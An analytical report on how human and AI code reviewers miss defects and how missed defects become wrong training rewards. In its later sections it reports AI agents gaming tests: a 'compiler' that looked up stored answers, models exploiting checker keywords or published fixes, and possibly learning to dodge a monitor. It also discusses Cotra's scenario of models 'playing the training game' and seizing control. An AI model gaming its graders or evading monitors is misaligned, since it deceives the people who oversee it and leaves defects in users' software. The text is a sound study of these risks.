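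Agreement between graders, which companies often use to check the quality of human ratings, was a poor guide to accuracy in Wen and colleagues' study. Two graders' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, but a grader's verdict and the correct verdict had a correlation of only 0.49.

If two graders agreed only because both could recognise correct programs, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement must therefore have come from something else, most likely from using similar tests. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a grader's verdict, so it predicted the verdict almost as well as another grader's verdict did.

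Extra graders won't catch a defect if they all try the same easy inputs and the program handles them. Three such graders will all approve the program, and the company will record perfect agreement.

Graders agree much less when the question is vague. Liu and colleagues also asked developers which of two model-written programs they would rather use. Three developers judged each pair of programs, across 309 tasks, but only 145 pairs had no conflicting preferences. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more when given a description of a particular bug to look for.

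Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because people have different tastes in code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) had 73 annotators compare solutions that differed in qualities such as the number of comments, where neither choice is a mistake. But when a single overall rating covers both taste and correctness, a grader who likes well-commented code may prefer a faulty program to a correct one with fewer comments. Liu and colleagues removed comments by default from the code in their test of correctness. When they put the comments back, two models they had trained to judge code became 6 to 10 percent less accurate at choosing the correct program. They did not run that comparison on people.

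### Programs of thousands of lines

All of these experiments used short programs. Wen and colleagues' model could write at most 384 tokens per program, and the average answer in McAleese and colleagues' training data was 300 to 400 tokens long. At about ten tokens a line, 400 tokens is roughly 40 lines.

The graders therefore had far more time per line than anyone judging a large codebase would. Fifty minutes for 40 lines is 48 lines an hour, about a sixth of the 300 lines an hour used in the earlier examples. At that pace, grading even a 5,000-line codebase would take 104 hours. Since people missed many defects even with this much time, they would probably miss a larger share in a large codebase, but neither study tested this.

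The studies also provide little evidence about defects that involve several files. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, and their critics could not look through a repository. OpenAI has since trained code reviewers that can search a whole repository and run the code, but the contractors' results come from single blocks of code that contained everything relevant.

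As with Carlini's compiler, running a large program may reveal defects that a reader would miss, though probably not rare errors or security holes.

Graders also have to answer a different question when the code is large. A 40-line puzzle solution is often completely correct, so it makes sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. A codebase of thousands of lines almost always contains some defect, so a grader could mark every codebase "wrong" and be correct nearly every time, but those grades wouldn't show which codebase was better. Graders of large codebases instead have to estimate the number and severity of the defects, or compare two codebases that both have some. Neither Wen and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues measured how accurately people can do that.

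## How much AI reviewers add to what people find

A model that finds more defects than people do, as CriticGPT did, helps people find more only if it finds defects they would have missed and they keep looking for the ones it misses.

### How a review agent works

When a developer opens a pull request, the review tool gives a language model the change, its description and a copy of the repository. The model outputs commands to open files or search for names, the tool runs them, and the model uses the results to choose where to look next. It then writes a list of findings, usually with the most serious first, which the tool posts as comments.

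An agent can read code outside the change because it can search the repository. In the earlier example of code that closes an account without checking who owns it, an agent could open `accounts.py`, read that callers must check ownership, and report that the new code doesn't.

Besides reporting defects, an agent can point people to the parts of a change that most need their attention, or decide that a change needs no human review. Pointing people to one file may lead them to neglect another. Letting changes skip human review helps people find more defects only if they spend the saved time on riskier changes.

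### CRBugBench

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that measures how many defects these agents find. Its 1,800 review tasks are based on bugs that people had found and fixed. Of these tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source repositories on GitHub and 800 from two private repositories at a large company.

In half of the GitHub tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before anyone merged the change. In the other half, the bug had passed review and someone fixed it later. The researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace those bugs to the changes that introduced them, and an AI model to remove wrong matches. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

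The agents reviewed each change without knowing that it contained a bug. Three AI judges then decided whether any of an agent's top five comments described the bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
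| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

Opus 5, the best of the ten models tested, took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per review. Part of its improvement over Opus 4.6, which was only five months older, came from writing more comments. Opus 5 averaged about six per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the top comment counts, the gap shrinks to 42 percent for Opus 5 and 36 percent for Opus 4.6.

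The 64.2 percent is the best evidence that agents can add to human review, because people had missed all of those bugs. But every model did worse on the bugs people had missed than on the bugs people had caught. Some bugs are evidently hard for both people and models, although mistakes in tracing the later bugs could also have lowered the scores.

Some of the conditions that made bugs harder for people to catch also made them harder for agents. When the number of changed lines was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), the odds of catching the bug were 41 percent lower, which would reduce a 72 percent chance to about 60 percent. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the change itself.

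On the private code, scores dropped by up to 25.5 percent (probably percentage points, which the paper uses for other differences). Only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46.1 percent on GitHub, but that difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the GitHub projects during training, perhaps including the later fixes. The researchers are certain that the private code was not in the training data, so the scores on it may better indicate how agents perform on a company's own code.

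The agents opened the defective file in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They spent about three-quarters of their steps reading and searching and only 8 percent running code. In one task, every model approved code whose behavior contradicted both a code comment and the pull request's description.

### Bugs that nobody has found

CRBugBench contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Suppose a codebase has 300 bugs, people have found 100 of them, and an agent catches 72 of those 100. If the agent also catches 150 of the other 200, its overall detection rate is 74 percent. If it catches only 20 of them, the rate is 31 percent. The benchmark would show 72 percent in both cases, and it can't show how many bugs people and agents both miss.

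The benchmark can't measure false alarms either. Opus 5 made about six comments in each review, and at most one could match the known bug. The others may describe real bugs nobody had noticed, or may be wrong, and a person would have to check them.

Other evidence suggests that this checking takes substantial effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of agents' code suggestions in reviews, compared with 56.5 percent of people's. Developers may have ignored some good suggestions, so the share they didn't adopt isn't a false-alarm rate. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

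Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1 percent of the GitHub bugs, compared with 50 percent for people alone. The 50 percent is a result of how the researchers built the benchmark, because they took half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those that reviewers had missed. The combined figure credits people with all of the bugs they caught and adds the agent's share of the rest:

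(100% + 64.2%) / 2 = 82.1%

The same design also weakens the study's finding that people are better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. Users will probably report a severe bug that reviewers miss, but they are unlikely to report a missed maintainability problem. Severe bugs would therefore be more common among the recorded misses even if reviewers were equally good at catching both.

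No people took part in the combined test. The 82.1 percent figure is based on the assumption that reviewers who see an agent's report will still catch everything they would have caught without it.

### When people start from an AI's review

An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' experience to review them. They asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a list of every planted problem, presented as an AI's work. Not everyone completed all three, and the researchers analysed 24 reviews of each kind.

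| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but no more of the ones planted in the code. Two other developers rated the planted problems as the most severe and GPT-4's additional ones as the least severe, so the review led people to report more minor problems. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, so even those rated severe did not always make the program misbehave. Using the review saved no time and didn't make developers more confident.

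The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. GPT-4's reviews already contained an average of 42 percent of the planted problems. Developers working alone found half of the problems. If they had also found half of the 58 percent that GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71 percent. Instead it was 50 percent, so they found roughly one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. In one program, for example, GPT-4 missed that the code converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The developers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's findings and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged.

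This calculation is rough, because it combines an average with a median and assumes that people and GPT-4 don't tend to miss the same problems. The developers may also have put in less effort once they had something to submit. Not every experiment has found harm from showing people earlier comments. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing comments helped reviewers find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

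The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. If developers find a problem half the time on their own, they could find it anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the time with GPT-4's review.

### Whether newer models change the result

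A better model should raise the total even if people remain anchored. If the AI finds a share *a* of the defects and the person finds a share *h* of those it missed, then

share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

| Share the AI finds | If the person finds 14% of the rest | If the person finds 50% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 50% | 71% |
| 72% | 76% | 86% |

With the better model, the anchored reviewer finds 76 percent of the defects instead of 50, but nearly all of those come from the AI's report. The developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it, which also suggests that better reports lead to better reviews. Anchoring would still make reviewers worse at finding defects the model misses, such as mistakes that only someone who knows the product would recognise.

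The experiment needs repeating with current models. In 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* called for comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue.

Until then, it is sensible to follow Tufano and colleagues' recommendation to show people the AI's review only after they have written their own. This keeps their search independent but saves no time. In randomised trials at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing reviewers AI-written fixes made reviews take longer, because reviewers felt obliged to check them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the code's authors and hid them from reviewers by default. Newman and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft who used AI review were no less likely to have difficulty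 keeping up.

### Changes that skip human review

Meta uses AI to decide which code changes people don't need to read. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that in one year, significant lines per change that people merged rose by 105.9 percent and changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer. The company attributes more than 80 percent of the growth to coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

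Meta's system, RADAR, puts most changes through these checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial regulation, as well as automated tools without an approved record.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service, and ranks it against other changes. By default, a human-written change has to be among the safest 5 percent. Most AI-written changes have to be in the safest 20 percent, but those from AI tasks with a good safety record can be anywhere in the safer half.
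3. A language model reads the change. It has to be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part is safe, for example because it only removes unused code, and it must find no sign of risk.
4. Automated tests have to pass.

If an AI-written change passes, it waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges without human review. The author of a human-written change that passes can merge it at once and have someone review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. Some bulk edits that follow a fixed rule skip the individual checks, because Meta has already approved the rule.

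RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

RADAR selects the safest changes, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 percent of changes, and these include 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, whoever reviewed them. The company also calculated its rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38 percent it did not merge, so the rates for the merged changes alone could differ.

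A fair test would send human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR approves and compare the outcomes with those of the remaining approved changes. Without such a test, the results show that Meta can pick out many changes that rarely cause trouble. That is useful, but it doesn't show how many defects people would have found in those changes, or whether reviewers found more elsewhere with the time they saved.

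### Defects that survived for years

The clearest evidence that AI can find what people miss comes from old code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Firefox's developers used an Anthropic model to search for security bugs. In a single release, they fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, and rated 180 of them as highly severe. They fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, although other models, other methods and outside researchers found some of the 423.

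A 20-year-old bug in Firefox's code for transforming XML documents could move a table to a new location in memory while another part of the program was still using the old location. Defects of this kind, in which a program uses a resource after releasing it, were far more common among the misses than the catches in the Chromium OS study. Another bug, 15 years old, appeared only when unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided, so someone reading only one of those parts would have had little chance of noticing it.

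Mozilla's system had the model write and run a test to show that each suspected bug was real. Its developers had previously tried older models that only read the code, but those raised too many false alarms to be practical. This test-based method works well for memory errors, which tools can detect automatically, but it would be harder to apply to a wrong discount or a missing business rule. People still had to write and review the fixes, and over 100 contributed code.

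The same model found much less in curl, another widely used program, which transfers data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer reports one minor vulnerability and about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. But curl's developers had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs found with AI tools in the previous eight to ten months, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, so fewer easily found bugs may have been left.

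These cases show that agents can find defects that years of human review and automated testing missed. They don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs remain in either program. They also don't show that people couldn't have found the bugs, since few people may have read the code closely.

### When the writer and the reviewer are alike

People wrote most of the code in Firefox and curl. When AI writes the code, an AI reviewer may miss the same defects that the AI writer missed. For example, a model that wrongly treats a function's results as sorted may write code that relies on that order, then approve the code because it makes the same error during review.

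In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming puzzles. Each model then corrected its own programs and the other's without running them. The study's counts show how often a reviewer's changes helped and how often they did harm.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
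| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Claude's success rate was 91.4 percent both before and after it reviewed its own work. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, and it broke more of the correct programs, so the unchanged rate isn't clear evidence that Claude has a blind spot for its own mistakes. A different reviewer helped only when it was the stronger programmer. But Claude made only ten mistakes, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from a different reviewer.

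*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found some benefit from mixing models. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Two-thirds of the material was tutorials and presentation scripts. Planted errors are also a poor test of blind spots, because they are not the mistakes the writing model would make itself.

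Yang and colleagues tested whether reviews by different AI models catch more real bugs than repeated reviews by one model. Three reviews by one model, combined into a single report, caught 68.0 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 53.6 percent of those found later. Reviews by three different models caught 66.8 and 52.8 percent, so mixing models gave no advantage. The three models came from only two companies, and the step that combined the reviews may have dropped some unusual findings.

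Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

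Sometimes no model has the information it needs to find a bug. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time. When finding a bug took specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, even with four models from three families. For one function that estimated an interest rate from nearby values, Claude objected to a harmless assumption about sorting in all five runs and declared the wrong method correct. A different model can't fix this kind of miss unless someone supplies the missing rule.

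### Whether people should still read every line

Some developers conclude that people should stop reviewing most code. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) argues that a backlog will form if agents write ten times as much code and a senior engineer must review every line. Laycock, chief technology officer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes that people make the important judgments earlier, by designing and programming together, and leave routine checks to automated tools. People would then review only exceptions, such as changes that cross a security boundary or that the team isn't confident about.

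She was replying to Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), which points out that reviews also spread knowledge and teach junior engineers. Houck wants AI to do the routine checks and flag risky changes so that people can concentrate on the parts that need judgment. He cites research in which developers said they did not want AI to merge changes or take final responsibility for them.

Laycock and Houck both want people to look at risky changes, but they disagree about whether reviewing ordinary ones is a good way for a team to keep understanding its software. Laycock is right that reading a finished change is a late and indirect way to learn about a system. But designing together can't catch mistakes an agent makes in carrying out a sound plan. In the payment function that loses a cent, for example, the purpose was clear and only the code was wrong.

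Reviewing by exception also requires the team to recognise the exceptions. Meta can estimate risk from a long record of changes and incidents, but a small company with a new codebase has no such record. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

The more radical proposal is a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents supersede human inspection. It accepts that a writer and reviewer from the same model family may miss the same defects, and proposes that several agents, potentially based on different models, must agree before a change goes ahead. The results on mixed models only weakly support relying on such agreement. Yang and colleagues think the evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow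 changes where a mistake would do little harm.

The benchmark gives an idea of what a team would lose by dropping either its human or its AI reviewers. Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but it caught almost two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed and that were found later.

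## How missed defects become wrong rewards

When a reviewer's verdict is also a human reward, a missed defect can affect the programs a model writes later as well as the one under review. The argument that this makes models worse has four steps:

1. A grade depends only on the defects that the grader finds.
2. The larger the program, the smaller the share of its defects a grader finds.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns a high grade.
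4. Training therefore stops discouraging the defects that graders don't find.

Each step is roughly true but has exceptions, and the exceptions decide how much harm the missed defects do.

### How often an approval is wrong

Suppose a grader approves or rejects each program. Let *q* be the share of programs that are defective, *d* the chance that the grader rejects a defective program, and *a* the chance that the grader rejects a correct one. Of all the programs, *q*(1 − *d*) are defective but approved, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) are correct and approved, so

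share of approved programs that are defective = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)]

The table shows 1,000 programs, of which 400 are defective. The grader wrongly rejects 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | *d* = 60% | *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective programs approved | 160 | 280 |
| Correct programs approved | 540 | 540 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 23% | 34% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 20% | 33% |

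In this formula, *d* refers to whole programs. A grader needs to find only one defect to reject a program, so *d* can be high for a program with many defects even if the grader misses most of them. But approving or rejecting whole programs still works badly for large codebases. If 95 percent of them are defective and *d* is 30 percent, then 94 percent of the approved ones are defective.

How much a model can learn from the grades depends on the same quantities. A correct program earns approval with probability 1 − *a* and a defective one with probability 1 − *d*, so being correct raises the chance of a reward by *d* − *a*. In the table, this advantage falls from 50 percentage points to 20. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that supply rewards, uses the same measure. If errors are random, theory predicts that a model learns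 more slowly as the advantage shrinks, learns nothing when the advantage is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

False approvals seem to do more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-writing experiment in which two training runs had the same advantage, 30 points. The model's final score was 14.6 when most of the errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

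One objection to step 1 is that a grader can penalise a defect without finding it. Someone who spots three careless mistakes may mark the whole program down, which also discourages the careless mistakes they missed. This works as long as programs with more visible defects also have more hidden ones. That is probably true of most code before training, but training can weaken this link by rewarding a model for removing only the visible defects.

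### Comparing two large codebases

Since most large codebases have defects, graders may do better by comparing two of them. In an earlier example, a person with 40 hours to review 100,000 lines found 6 percent of the defects. Suppose this person grades two codebases of that size, one with 20 defects and the other with 10, and prefers the one where they find fewer. On average, they will find 1.2 defects in the worse codebase and 0.6 in the better one.

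The actual numbers will vary by chance. Suppose they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. Then the better codebase wins about 51 percent of the time, the two tie 31 percent of the time, and the worse one wins 19 percent of the time (the figures are rounded). If the grader settles ties by tossing a coin, the grader will pick the better codebase only about 66 percent of the time, even though the other has twice as many defects.

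Errors like these average out over many comparisons. If the grader adds up the defects found in 15 such pairs, the better set of codebases will have the lower total about 95 percent of the time. Human rewards can therefore still be useful when the detection rate is low, but they take more hours to produce. At 40 hours per codebase, grading 15 pairs takes 1,200 hours.

Automated tests can also cover less of a program as it grows. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 systems from scratch, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. The specification also required the features to work together, so the researchers then ran hidden tests that used several of them at once.

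The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of task size, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The number of visible tests barely changed with size, averaging 53 for tasks under 10,000 lines and 54 for those over 25,000. The largest programs therefore had about one test per thousand lines, compared with about ten in the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of thinner testing. However, a human grader with a fixed number of hours also has less time per line as the program grows.

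Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. One agent clearly did this when it produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would also leave a gap. The agents were revising their code to pass the tests, but they weren't being trained on the results.

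More capable models had smaller gaps. They were better at getting the features to work together, even though the visible tests didn't require it. This counts against the simplest version of step 4, because a model can leave fewer hidden defects as its general ability improves, without being rewarded for it.

### Random errors and predictable ones

In a common training method, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight programs, four correct and four defective, and the grader rejects only two of the defective ones. The other six score above average, so training makes all six more likely, including the two defective ones the grader missed. If the grader approves all eight, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from them.

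When the grader's errors are random, the same kind of defect gets through on one task and not on the next. Over many tasks, correct programs still earn more reward, so training pushes the model towards writing them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of a set of maths questions. The model's score on a standard maths test still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. However, another model collapsed with only 30 percent reversed.

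Systematic errors depend on some feature of the work, so they recur whenever that feature does. Suppose a program has 20 defects, graders can see 6 of them, and a model has time to fix 10.

| What the model fixes | Visible defects left | Hidden defects left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | About 3 | About 7 | 10 |
| The 6 visible ones, then 4 others | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the 6 visible ones | 0 | 14 | 14 |

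A model that fixes the visible defects first gets a perfect grade, even though its code is just as defective as that of a model that fixes ten defects at random. A model that fixes only the visible defects also gets a perfect grade, even though its code is worse than that of the other two. It would beat the model that fixes ten at random more than 99 percent of the time, and repeating the comparison would only make the worse model more certain to win.

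The model's attempts vary, and those without visible defects get higher rewards, so training makes them more common. This happens even if the model has no information about what graders can see.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types of error by training small models to do arithmetic. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. The researchers then used a checker that approved any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and, according to Gupta and Joshi, stopped improving at 64 percent correct, compared with 86 percent under an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and ended with less than 1 percent correct.

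Another of their checkers was more like a hurried code reviewer, approving wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, nearly all of the model's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so almost every attempt earned a reward and training did little to make the answers exactly right. Human graders could have the same effect if they approve code that works on ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones.

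### When weak grading does little harm

The best evidence against this worry comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used real flaws in tests rather than invented ones. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the training five times.

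Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward on the weak tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48 percent were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of problems with the larger set. Yet on new tasks, the copy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other copy, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data.

False approvals also didn't become more common during training. The model was already writing the same wrong programs before training, and it apparently never learned to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results on these points.

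This careful study shows that rewarding defective code does not always make a model measurably worse. But the training was short, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the programs were tiny. The weak tests may also have had different gaps on different tasks. In the largest group of false approvals, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model may have had no single trick to learn.

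People probably miss the same kinds of defects repeatedly. In the study by Wen and colleagues, graders relied on simple inputs for one puzzle after another, and a model trained on a reward that imitated them got more of its wrong programs approved.

Step 4 is therefore right that training no longer directly discourages hidden defects, but they won't necessarily increase. If the skills that remove visible defects also remove hidden ones, both will fall. Hidden defects are more likely to increase when work on visible defects takes away from work on hidden ones, as when a model has a limited number of steps and uses them all on what graders will notice.

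### Models that aim for approval

A model might also work out what its graders look for. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a very capable model by having people reward its work on many kinds of tasks. For software, the reward might depend on how fast the code runs, whether a compiler or a human reviewer catches bugs in it, and how good its style seems.

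Cotra argues that such a model would learn a great deal about its graders, because it would get constant feedback from them and would have read about how people train models. Since people make systematic mistakes, the model would sometimes get more reward by doing what looks good to them than by doing what they want. Suppose this happens on one task in 100. A model that always does what people want gets less reward on that task than a model that aims for approval, and no more on the other 99. Training would therefore favour aiming for approval, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

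Cotra also concludes that a model trained this way would probably try to take control from people. That conclusion depends on three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training works well enough to produce them, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts these assumptions to make the scenario clear and doesn't defend them as predictions. The point about grading requires only that the model can predict which work will pass, and that on some tasks graders pass incorrect work or fail correct work.

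Large codebases provide plenty of such tasks, because graders find few of the defects. But most missed defects don't increase the model's reward. Leaving a bug in place helps only if avoiding it would have required a sacrifice, such as time the model could have used for a feature that graders would see. The model also has to predict correctly what the grader will miss, because it loses reward when it is wrong.

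Some people have suggested to Cotra that honest behaviour might be simpler to learn, so training would find it first and keep it even if it earned slightly less reward. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model but too weak to find the strategy that earns more. Neither side has direct evidence about models that capable. Zhang's small models didn't learn to exploit their tests, but they also had little ability to understand how they were graded.

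### What AI companies use as rewards

The defects people miss may matter much less if companies base their rewards for code on tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of research, finds that rewards based on running the code, as tests do, remain the most common, although those based on preferences are growing fastest.

The most detailed account from a company is *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models. They describe four sources of reward:

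- tests, for fixing problems in existing code
- an AI judge that clicks through a finished web page, for visual work
- the reactions of people using a coding assistant
- an AI agent that inspects a whole codebase, for large projects built from scratch

People's judgments still affect training. An AI model classified 535,737 exchanges between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant by the engineers' reactions. Excluding opening requests, 20 percent of the reactions were negative, 3.5 percent were positive and the rest were neutral. Training on these reactions raised the coding model's score on one internal benchmark from 15 to 28 percent. But an engineer who overlooks a defect will probably move on to the next request, so their reaction won't train the model to avoid that defect.

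Tests also miss defects, so the formula for wrong approvals applies to them, with *d* as the chance that a defective program fails the tests. Their errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from one popular benchmark. On 28.5 percent of those tasks, an AI attacker passed the tests with a patch known to be wrong, after repeated attempts.

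Tests can reject working solutions as well as pass faulty ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks taken from real repositories, and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Engineers judged that in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, the main problem was that an incomplete solution could pass the tests. Other tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. SWE-Bench Pro is used to measure models, but the Qwen Team builds training tasks in much the same way, from pull requests and the tests that came with them.

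A model can also pass good tests by improper means. When the Qwen Team trained a model on tests alone, about 29 percent of its attempts on three benchmarks passed while showing suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published fix. In a model trained with a monitor that penalised this behaviour, that share fell to 0.6 percent, and the share of attempts that passed without setting off the monitor rose from 40 to 61 percent. Some of the fall could come from the model learning to avoid what the monitor checks for, although reviewers kept looking for new tricks and adding them to the monitor.

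Grading with tests therefore avoids some of the errors human graders make but introduces others, and people or AI models still have to decide what the tests should require.

### What maintainers think of code that passes

Researchers can estimate how much tests leave out by asking experts to review code that has passed them. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues did this at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited four maintainers from three open-source Python projects. The maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests.

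The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which patches came from AI, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches.

METR divided maintainers' acceptance rates by that figure, 68 percent, to adjust for differences in their judgment. A model whose patches they accepted 34 percent of the time would therefore score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were an average of 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points without it. About half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

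Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons: some didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The problems in the last group mostly affect maintainability, so the 24-point gap is not the share of patches with functional defects. But a reward based only on the tests would have given all of these patches the same score as the ones maintainers accepted.

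Tests seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting a patch that a maintainer would accept. In a small check of 27 tasks, METR found only one where this had happened.

The 68 percent figure is also a reason to doubt rewards based on human review. If every previously merged patch was good, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32 percent of good work, over three times the false alarm rate in the earlier formula. With *d* at 60 percent, that rate would reduce the advantage of correct work over defective work from 50 points to 28.

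That is probably too harsh on the maintainers. A project's standards can rise, and some merged patches may have had real faults. The maintainers also rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to acceptable, on average, so many rejections were probably over small problems. An approve-or-reject reward would give a patch that needs only one better name the same score as a patch that does nothing.

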